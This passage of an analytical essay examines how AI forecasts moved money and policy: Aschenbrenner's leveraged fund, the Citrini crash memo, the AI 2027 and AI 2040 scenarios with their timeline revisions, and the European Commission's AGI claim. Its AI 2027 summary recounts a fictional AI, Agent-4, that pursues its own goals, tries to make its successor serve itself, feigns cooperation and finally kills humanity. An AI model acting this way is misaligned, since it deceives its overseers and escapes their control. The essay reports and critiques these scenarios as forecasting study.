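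Borrowing explains how a fund can be broadly right about AI and still lose nearly all its money. Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and borrows $300 to buy $400 of shares. If the shares rise by 17%, it gains $68. If they fall by 17%, it loses $68 of its $100, and a fall of 25% leaves it with nothing. A recovery the following year would come too late, because the lenders want their money now.

The Free Press described his approach as "going full Kelly", after a formula for how much to stake on a favourable bet. For a bet that doubles the stake or loses it, the fraction of one's money to stake is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the chance of winning. A gambler who thinks she will win 75% of the time should stake half her money. If her true chance is 55%, she should stake only a tenth. If she overestimates her chances and stakes half each time, she will eventually lose nearly everything, even though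 the odds are in her favour.

The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. This implies that it multiplied its money more than fivefold in the first half of the year. Of two investors who backed the same forecast, one who put in $100 at the start of January had about $188 by the end of September, while one who put in $100 at the end of June had $35.

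Running the fund was a form of self-binding for Aschenbrenner. But hedge fund managers invest mostly other people's money and usually keep a share of the gains without refunding losses, so their stake in the losses is smaller than their stake in the gains. The collapse also drew regulatory attention. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, reported in August that the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked major banks for information about the fund's trading, but added that such an inquiry doesn't mean the fund is under investigation.

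Aschenbrenner's forecasts became bolder after the loss. In the letter of 24 November, which runs to more than 160 pages, he predicted "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). He expected Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. According to 凤凰网, he admitted that he had assumed the curve behind these two figures rather than fitting it to data. The figures are therefore less well supported than the essay's forecasts, which came with graphs whose lines readers could check. The letter also promotes Anthropic, in which the fund has a stake of about $5 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*.

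He changed how he handled risk. He stopped borrowing, suspended his bets against companies and started looking for a chief risk officer. "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," he wrote. But the fund was buying AI shares again by September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* lists a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, a computing company whose shares fell 58% in October, though he may have sold the stake before the fall. He has also talked to banks about borrowing again.

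Aschenbrenner's lenders reacted to the loss faster than he did. JPMorgan withdrew its credit, and Jefferies had earlier declined his business over doubts about how he hedged. A bank that lends against shares cares about what they would sell for this week, and it can't use a forecast for 2028 to estimate that price. Elon Musk made a similar point on X. He agreed with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence and robots but thought timing mattered enormously for an investor.

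### Did the essay produce a Manhattan Project proposal?

Aschenbrenner had also predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI, in an effort he called "The Project". In November 2024, five months after the essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report to Congress. Its top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024).

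Many people assumed that Aschenbrenner had persuaded the Commission with his essay. The essay did circulate widely. Ivanka Trump shared it online, and the headline of *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) credits him with "outsize influence from Silicon Valley to D.C." If he did persuade the Commission, his forecast was helping to bring about the government project it described, which would be a clear case of performativity.

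But the usual case for Aschenbrenner's influence on the Commission rests on timing and a shared analogy. Better evidence would be a citation in the Commission's report, a meeting with its members, or a draft from before June 2024 that lacked the proposal. The analogy is weak evidence because it didn't originate with him. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how such a programme might work, notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years, and that the idea "hit the mainstream" with his essay. So he popularised the idea, but the Commission could have picked it up from him, from someone who had read him, or from the discussion that was already under way.

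The Commission also had its own reasons to recommend a race. Congress had created it to look for threats from China, so it was likely to recommend one in any technology that seemed important. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal by arguing that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power. That argument applies equally well whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040. Critics also found basic mistakes in the report, including a reference to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Someone who had closely read "Situational Awareness", which is 165 pages by a former OpenAI researcher, would probably have avoided that mistake, but a single error is only weak evidence that the Commission hadn't studied it.

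At most, this evidence supports the claim that the essay made the proposal easier to raise in public. Congress has not acted on the proposal, so the case can't show that the forecast changed what the government did either.

### A memo from June 2028

James van Geelen, who runs Citrini Research, wrote "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" with Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and former Citadel analyst. They published it on Sunday 22 February 2026. In the preface, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they wanted to explore a risk that few people had modelled. They then drop the disclaimer and write in the past tense, as if looking back on a crash from June 2028. This is a clear example of the "as if" that Beckert borrowed from novels.

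"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" assumes that the optimists are right about AI and that this turns out to be bad for the economy. In the scenario, AI agents become good enough to do much office work. Companies lay off staff, protect their profits, and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them lay off more. The people who lose their jobs are well paid, a group that accounts for a large share of consumer spending. Some take worse jobs, which pushes down wages there. As spending falls, other companies lose sales and cut costs in the same way. The essay calls this the "intelligence displacement spiral", one of the section titles listed by Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that reads such essays aloud.

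Meanwhile, consumers get agents too. Many businesses earn money because people don't have the time or patience to look for something cheaper. Agents don't have those limits, so they compare every delivery app and find ways to avoid card fees. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* quotes the scenario's term for what then disappears, a "giant rent-extraction layer" built on human limitations.

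The trouble then spreads to lenders. Private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies on the assumption that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. When customers stop renewing, the loans go bad. Investors then start to doubt the mortgages of people with excellent credit, who had borrowed against salaries that no longer exist. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its 2026 peak.

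Each step in the scenario follows from the one before, but all of them have to happen quickly, before governments or central banks do much about them. The most questionable step is the fall in spending. Suppose a company replaces $100 of wages with $20 of AI, and the workers used to spend $90 of those wages. The company saves $80. If it cuts its prices by that amount, its customers can spend the money on something else, and total spending hardly falls. If it pays the $80 to rich shareholders who spend $10 and leave the rest in the bank, total spending drops by about $80, apart from whatever the AI supplier spends. The memo's scenario requires something close to the second case across most of the economy.

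### The Monday after

On Monday 23 February the S&P 500 fell by about 1%, the technology-heavy Nasdaq by about 1.1% and the Dow Jones by about 1.7%. American Express and DoorDash, both named as victims in the memo, each lost roughly 7%. IBM lost about 13%.

Since Friday, the Supreme Court had also struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he had responded over the weekend with a new worldwide tariff, which he raised to 15%. On the day of the selloff, Anthropic announced that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that still runs on many IBM machines, which was bad news for IBM. Investors were already nervous. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) describes a year of repeated selloffs over AI, and concludes only that this one "may have been the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

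Economists separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved given what the whole market did, and treat the remainder as the effect of news about that company. If American Express normally moves 1.2 times as much as the market, a 1% fall in the market explains 1.2 points of its loss and leaves nearly 6 unexplained. Tariffs are a poor explanation for the rest, and a poorer one for DoorDash's loss, since DoorDash imports little. The memo is a better explanation, but it would be wrong to attribute IBM's loss or the whole fall in the indexes to it.

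By Wednesday evening the S&P 500 was higher than it had been the previous Friday. This doesn't mean the fear had gone, because a broad index can recover while the companies in the memo stay down. War with Iran began that Saturday, and prices from then on are very weak evidence of the memo's effect.

### The replies

Citadel Securities, a trading firm and sister company of the hedge fund Citadel, published a rebuttal within days. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the firm thinks the real crisis is ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals. The firm noted that job advertisements for software engineers were rising, which would be unexpected if AI was about to replace them. It argued that companies adopt new technology slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, however fast the technology improves. It also argued that if everyone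 tried to automate at once, the price of computing would rise until people were cheaper for some of the work, and that higher productivity normally lowers prices, which leaves customers with more to spend.

The last argument is the strongest, and it directly addresses the $80 in the example above. The point about job advertisements is weaker, since the memo was about the following two years. History partly supports both sides. In early nineteenth-century Britain, output per worker grew for decades while wages hardly moved, a period economic historians call Engels' pause. So the gains from new machines can bypass workers for a long time, but that period did not end in the sudden collapse of demand that the memo describes.

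The economist Paul Krugman compared the episode to the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, in which Orson Welles presented a Martian invasion as a series of news bulletins and supposedly caused a panic. Both stories borrowed a form that people associate with facts, a news bulletin in one case and a research note in the other. But historians now think that few listeners panicked in 1938 and that newspapers inflated the story afterwards. Reports that a blog post crashed the market may also be exaggerated, since the claim makes a tempting headline.

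It is too early to judge the accuracy of "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", since its scenario runs to 2028. AI shares did badly in July and October 2026, but investors were worried then that spending on AI would not pay off, whereas the memo warned that it would pay off too well. Aschenbrenner has since moved closer to the memo's view. In his November letter he predicted, as a forecast rather than a scenario, that 80% of the companies in the S&P 500 would lose most of their value.

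### Why prices can move on a story that few people believe

A share price depends on unlikely bad outcomes as well as likely ones. Suppose an investor expects an index fund to be worth 100 if nothing goes wrong and 62 if the Citrini crisis happens. If she gives the crisis a 1% chance, she should value the fund at 99.62. If she reads the memo and raises the chance to 4%, the value drops to 98.48, even though she still thinks it 96% likely that the crisis won't happen. That is a fall of just over 1%, about what the S&P 500 lost on the Monday. Because people dread losing money in a crisis, when they may also lose their jobs, an even smaller increase in the estimated chance could have the same effect.

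Three percentage points is still a large change to make in response to a blog post that contained no new data. It might be reasonable for someone who had never connected office job losses with loans to software companies. Otherwise it looks more like the mistake of Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters, who judged an outcome more probable after reading how it might happen.

A trader can also sell without changing her mind about AI. Suppose she thinks the memo is nonsense but sees a 40% chance that frightened readers will push DoorDash down by 10% tomorrow, and expects no change otherwise. On average she expects a 4% loss, so if selling today and buying back later costs half a percent, she should sell. If enough traders reason this way, the price falls even if none of them believes the story. John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces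 that other readers will find prettiest. Traders here are similarly trying to predict how others will react to the memo.

If investors had come to think a crisis was more likely, prices should have stayed lower until some news reassured them. If they were only guessing what other investors would do, prices should have recovered once the selling had clearly stopped. The index's quick recovery fits the second explanation better, although relief about tariffs could also have caused it.

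Guesses about other people's trades did much more harm in July. According to Roytburg, rival traders worked out which shares Aschenbrenner's fund owned and bet against them because they expected the fund would have to sell. They could profit whether or not superintelligence was two years away.

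## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a prediction and a plan by the same authors

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) asked readers to judge *AI 2027* as a prediction, whereas Citrini told readers that its memo was not one. *AI 2027* gives a detailed account of how AI overtakes people. Its stated goal is "predictive accuracy", and it encourages critics to state their disagreements so that everyone can check later who was right. In July 2026 four of the five authors and two new colleagues published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario about what governments should do instead.

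### A race with two endings

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that represents whichever AI developer is in the lead. In mid-2025, AI agents can order a burrito but often bungle their tasks. OpenBrain then builds the world's largest data centres and trains Agent-1 with 200 times the computation used for GPT-4. The company concentrates on models that speed up AI research, because automating its own research can put it further ahead of its rivals.

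China responds in 2026 by gathering its AI projects around a company called DeepCent, and in February 2027 it steals Agent-2. In March, OpenBrain's AI programmers overtake its best human engineers. Progress then speeds up until OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does research better than any person but has goals of its own. Agent-4 tries to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Staff find evidence of this, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to keep going.

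In the "race" ending, the committee keeps going because China is close behind. The AI pretends to cooperate until it no longer needs people, then kills them in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops Agent-4, the president merges the American projects, and researchers build a model that follows orders. People survive, but very few have any power. Alexander, who rewrote the team's drafts in a livelier style, called the likely result of success "technofeudalism" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

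The authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They wrote the race ending first, then added a second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's podcast that very few people were thinking about superintelligence through "actual concrete stories".

The team also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players make decisions for governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. An exercise can expose a weak step in the plot, because a player may refuse to take it. Exercises provide little evidence about dates, since the organisers tell the players what AI can do at each stage. The dates came from separate supplements, which explain the team's reasoning on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals AI might acquire.

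### The most likely year and the median

The authors never expected the whole story to come true. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% probability to the particular goals the AI acquires in the story. A plot built on several choices this unlikely has almost no chance of coming true in full.

They thought AGI more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other single year (the mode), but their medians, the years by which they gave it an even chance of having arrived, were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, and 45% later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she thinks it 70% likely that AGI won't have arrived by the end of that year, and her median is 2029.

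When the scenario came out, Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". The authors added a clarification to its front page in November 2025. By then many people had understandably taken the year in the title as the forecast, since far more people see a title than read an explanation of modes and medians.

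### Measuring AI by the length of a task

The forecast of automated coding leaned heavily on a measure from METR, the group that later analysed OpenAI's loss figures. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures, which one can write as

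P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model succeeds at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. The model itself may finish a one-hour task in two minutes or spend all night on it.

In the original forecast, the authors estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", meaning AI that can do any coding task their best engineers can, much faster and more cheaply. One method extrapolated the time horizon, using the stricter version at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The forecaster takes today's horizon, guesses what horizon a superhuman coder would need, counts the doublings in between, and multiplies by the time each doubling takes. The other method started from a benchmark of AI research tasks and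 added time for each gap between the benchmark and real work.

Suppose today's horizon is one hour and a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1,000 hours, or about half a year of full-time work. The horizon must then double ten times, which takes 70 months at seven months per doubling or 40 months at four.

The authors also thought each doubling might be quicker than the last. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so the later doublings may require few new skills. If the first doubling takes seven months and each one after it takes 10% less time, ten doublings take 46 months and twenty take 61. The total stays below 70 months however many doublings are needed. The date then hardly depends on the required horizon, although that looked like the hardest thing to guess. It depends on how fast the doublings shorten, which nobody can estimate reliably from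 a few years of data on models.

By August 2026 the authors were saying much the same. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) list among the method's "huge weaknesses" that people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen, and that perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to full automation. The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with the horizon on METR's own tasks, it is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen work inside AI companies. A model with a ten-hour horizon on METR's tasks could therefore have a horizon of about 200 hours on the easily checked tasks and about four hours on the company work.

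The August update added a method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at full automation, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((V − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle guesses were that uplift is 2 today, that it will be 20 at full automation, and that the part above 1 doubles every five months. Going from 2 to 20 then takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. But the present uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in a survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives the spring of 2030.

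The authors found it encouraging that estimates based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than it sounds, because they chose the inputs for all three and admit they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views.

### What made the scenario credible

Kokotajlo had posted an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it, he correctly predicted that models would reason in written steps, developers would spend more computation while a model is answering, training runs would cost $100 million, and the United States would impose sweeping controls on chip exports. His co-authors concede that he also got many things wrong. For instance, he expected AI propaganda to matter more than it has, and Second Thoughts, a newsletter on AI, quotes an author admitting that it "hasn't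 been as effective as feared".

That record supports some parts of AI 2027 better than others. In 2021 Kokotajlo mostly extended existing trends, and he does so again for about the first two years of AI 2027. Then AI starts to do the research, and there is no earlier case to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo himself has called the second scenario more speculative for this reason.

Kokotajlo had also left OpenAI in April 2024 because he thought the company put rapid product development ahead of safety, according to *AI Futures Project*, a Wikipedia article on the organisation he then founded. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares for refusing. OpenAI later let him keep them. This is self-binding in Beckert's sense, and stronger than a fund manager's, because Kokotajlo stood to gain nothing if he was right. It shows that he sincerely distrusted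 OpenAI, but it has little bearing on whether 2027 was a good guess.

Other people's standing also added to the scenario's credibility. Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme at RAND, an American research institute, and Alexander brought a large readership. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, recommended the scenario, though he added that "nobody has a crystal ball" and praised it for raising questions.

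AI 2027 probably stood out mostly because of its detail, since plenty of experts had already named a year. The scenario gives revenue, computing power and security levels for each stage, with footnotes. About a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. The detail made the story vivid in the way Tversky and Kahneman warned about, but it also gave critics specific claims to check.

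### Readers in the White House

The columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo on his New York Times podcast in May 2025 (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Later that month, Vice President JD Vance came on the podcast and said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if America paused and China didn't.

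In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a critic who writes as SE Gyges takes this exchange as proof that the scenario backfired. If its authors wanted officials to take a pause seriously, the critic argues, they should not have centered the plot on an arms race with China or made only the American AI safe. The authors said in a footnote that they hoped nothing they depicted would happen, but SE Gyges thinks their intention hardly matters because people read the story as a recommendation.

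Commenters replied that this was uncharitable, since Vice President Vance had discussed a pause without dismissing it, and Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade before AI 2027. They are right that the scenario didn't start the race. But Vance did not name anything he had done, or decided against, because of what he read, and his worry about China could have come from AI 2027 or from almost any briefing on the subject. The best sign of influence would be the scenario's own remedy appearing in later policy, but AI 2027 deliberately offered no remedies.

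In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected AGI around 2030. Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI and the other White House reader we know of, complained publicly. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long doubted that AGI is near, describes Krishnan as furious at having been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". Marcus went further and claimed that America had built its "entire national policy" on AI around the idea that AGI is near.

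Krishnan's complaint shows that he knew the forecast and thought it had influenced people, but not that he or anyone else had acted on it. The administration had started to promote data centres before the scenario appeared, and officials who believed its "race" ending were unlikely to respond by building faster. The administration also wanted few rules for AI, which gave it an interest in discrediting a famous warning.

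The complaint reveals more about credibility. It came more than a year before 2027, so no deadline had passed. Kokotajlo had only changed his estimate when the evidence changed, as a forecaster who cares about accuracy should, and he lost credibility with an official for it. A forecaster who cared only about influence might have kept quiet about the change.

Donors made the best-documented decisions after the scenario came out. Manifund's fundraising page, *AI Futures Project*, lists a grant of $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and another $3.05 million from private donors by September 2025. These donors had presumably read or heard about the scenario, and they funded the same team to write more.

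### Two-thirds of the predicted speed

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, grades the team's own forecasts. For each number in the scenario, it estimates a pace of progress, where 1 means that real progress is as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
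| Leading company's annual revenue rate | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months among US companies |
| 80% time horizon | Pace of 1 | 1.04 against the model, 0.66 against the published graph |

The last row has two answers because the authors drew the curve in their original graph incorrectly. The forecast of time horizons was almost perfect when measured against a central path from their model, but real progress was about a third slower than the curve readers saw.

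Overall, the team estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the 21 months from April 2025 to January 2027 become 32, so the takeoff that the scenario places in 2027 would start around the end of that year and finish in mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the team expected the takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including agents that impress people in demonstrations but find few regular users, and coding tools that become popular among specialists.

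Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first. A plain average of all 15 would have given 75% rather than 65%. Second Thoughts made a more serious objection, that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. It pointed out that uplift, which matters most for whether AI will soon speed up its own development, was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the authors replied that revenue, graded at 80% of the predicted level, had since overtaken the prediction. Higher revenue suggests that AI is useful, but customers can pay a great deal for AI that doesn't make AI research much faster.

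In August Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. Part of the rise may come from a change of metrics, because they had dropped some old predictions from the comparison, including one about a coding test that the models had failed to meet in time. Their biggest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, which they blamed partly on their choice of survey. Contrary to the story, China had not pooled its projects by mid-2026, and American companies had worse security than OpenBrain.

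This is an impressive record for the first year and a half, even allowing for the authors grading their own predictions. It covers only the part of the story that they wrote by extending trends.

### The dates move out and back

Forecasts of when coding will be fully automated changed substantially during 2026. The milestone is the "automated coder", which is slightly easier to reach than the original "superhuman coder" milestone.

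| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, in the Irish Examiner, reported in January that the authors had pushed back their forecast for superintelligence to 2034. Two months earlier, Marcus had concluded that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was".

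Then the trend reversed. Time horizons had begun to double about every four months, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. The AI Futures Project also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept insisting that automated research was close. The team reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected it by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it. This is sensible, but it means the forecast partly reflects the companies' expectations, and outsiders may take it for an independent check on them.

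FutureSearch's forecasters, who had contributed the most cautious of the original coding forecasts, found the scenario far-fetched in 2025. In their *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026), they found parts of it unnervingly familiar. In the story, Agent-1 becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic had just reported the same of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic restricted the model to about 40 organisations, much as OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself.

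Other parallels are looser. In the story, officials push "AI safety sympathizers" out of OpenBrain in May 2027. The Pentagon declared all of Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026 after it refused some military uses, and a judge blocked the decision. Anyone who looks for matches in such a detailed story will find some, and FutureSearch admits it could not measure how many details were right. It moved its median only from 2032 to 2031, which seems about right for this kind of evidence.

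By the time Kokotajlo testified before the Senate in September 2026, his median had moved back to near 2027, the year in the scenario's title. Lifland's had also moved away and returned to about where it started. When AI 2027 came out, he expected a superhuman coder in 2030, and after sixteen months of revisions he expected an automated coder in January 2030.

The largest revision followed on 10 November. METR had investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company was now making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. The AI speed-up had been the weakest part of the February grading, but it was now the main reason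 to expect a takeoff on time. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large had less than a 4% chance in even the most aggressive version of their model.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

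Cotra (2026) likewise calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Six years earlier, her median forecast for transformative AI was about 2050.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why forecasters needed METR to tell them what the companies had been saying for months. One answer is that METR, unlike the companies, has no interest in saying it. Still, METR studied only one company over a short period, and its range is wide. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the part due to AI is only about 1.2, and progress is probably behind the scenario's schedule again.

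In November 2025, Marcus correctly said that the scenario's authors had moved their forecast away from 2027 and that the future was very unlikely to unfold exactly as they had described. They would have agreed with both points. His confidence that AGI would not arrive before 2029 now looks misplaced, although he could still be right.

### A plan for 2040

Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced their second scenario, *AI 2040*, on 9 July as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, and they delay its arrival from 2030 to 2040. Companies must make all their AI research public, and dozens of them around the world catch up with the leaders. Each side can destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses.

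Like the IEA's net-zero scenario, Plan A is normative, but the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2040*, also contains predictions. Although the authors do not expect governments to adopt the plan, they predict what would happen if governments did. For example, they calculate that the average person's real wealth would grow about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, even with strict limits on AI and robots.

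They chose a story because they think most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write down, step by step, how they would succeed. They call this exercise "scenario scrutiny" and complain that people rarely apply it to their own ideas. Testing for coherence this way is useful because a plan that contradicts itself on paper won't work in practice, but a coherent plan can still have no chance of adoption.

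A reader, Csaba Tóth, raised that problem on launch day. Tóth argued that most politicians treat AI and their dealings with China as unrelated, whereas the authors assume that by 2028 political leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from those dealings. Tóth also thought the authors had left out a government takeover of the AI companies, which would have obvious political appeal.

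The two scenarios need different tests. If 2027 passes without a takeoff, AI 2027 was too early, however useful it was to read. If governments ignore Plan A, we won't learn whether it would have worked, and its predictions about wealth or safety will never be tested. If they adopt it and AI still escapes control, the plan was bad. The titles don't make this difference obvious, and someone who sees "AI 2027" followed a year later by "AI 2040" could easily conclude that the authors had pushed their AGI forecast back by 13 years, when they were bringing it forward.

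### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The authors wanted AI 2027 to be accurate but hoped it wouldn't come true. If officials had believed it and stopped the AI race, the prediction would have been wrong because the warning had worked, as happened with predictions about the ozone layer.

Suppose a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving by a given date if nobody holds development back, and governments or companies have a 10% chance of preventing it. The overall chance is 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%. If a frightening forecast raises the chance of intervention to 30%, the overall chance falls to 42%, although nothing about the technology has changed. A forecaster therefore has to predict the effect of her own forecast if she publishes the overall figure, but not if she publishes the 60%.

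For a long time the authors hadn't settled whether their forecasts allowed for political delays. Their supplements implied that they did, but some of the authors assumed there would be none. In August 2026 they decided that all their forecasts would assume development goes as fast as technically feasible, which they thought was more informative than guessing how likely a slowdown was.

It also makes the forecasts more useful to anyone deciding whether to slow AI down, who needs to know what would happen otherwise. In the November update, the authors call for companies to pause or substantially slow their most advanced work, followed by an international agreement along the lines of Plan A. People who want a pause have a reason to prefer short timelines, which strengthen their case, so it counts in the authors' favour that they lengthened theirs throughout 2025.

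The drawback is that a slowdown would make the forecast impossible to score. OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026, which probably isn't the "substantial deliberate slowdown" the authors have in mind. They haven't said how long a pause must last to count, and if 2027 ends without a superhuman researcher, whether they were wrong will depend on that minimum length.

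## The European Commission's claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026

Vice President Vance read AI 2027 but never named anything he did because of it. Ursula von der Leyen's use of a forecast is better documented. She is president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws and budgets. In a 2025 speech, she repeated a forecast of AI progress and explained what she thought it justified. A civil liberties group asked for the evidence, and the Commission named its sources.

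### From "some expect" to "we expect"

The forecast first appears in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025), which she gave in Paris on 11 February. She said, "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," but did not say who expected this.

By 20 May the Commission had adopted the forecast. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), she recalled that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She now expected it "already next year". The date was almost the same as in February, but "some expect" had become "we expect". Anthropic had made a similar change in March, when it presented Amodei's earliest plausible date to Washington as the date it expected. Both forecasts were stated more confidently when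 presented to people who might plan around them.

She gave no source for either date. The EU had designed its current budget in 2019 and 2020, when 2050 was not an unusual guess. Cotra's median forecast in 2020 was about the same, although for a different milestone.

### The names in the disclosure

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) requested the documents behind the claim and waited about three months for an answer. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), the Commission cited its departments' professional knowledge and the scientific literature. It also named the chief executives Amodei, Altman and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips AI developers buy, and the researcher Yoshua Bengio, who had recommended AI 2027.

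Neither Amodei's nor Altman's 2024 essay justified the Commission's words "we expect", since Amodei had only called 2026 possible and Altman had pointed to a later date. Anthropic's advice to the US government would have supported the claim better.

It is also unclear when the Commission found its sources. One link in its answer to the ICCL contained an address associated with ChatGPT, and the ICCL complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot without disclosing it. A spokesperson told RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, that staff use AI in their daily work but "there is always human oversight". If staff used ChatGPT to find support for the sentence after the request arrived, the list may not show what the speechwriter had read. The phrase "some expect" in the February speech counts against this, since it suggests that the speechwriter already had particular people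 in mind. But a list drawn up months later is weaker evidence of the speechwriter's sources than an annotated draft of the speech would be.

### The scientists' letter and the reply

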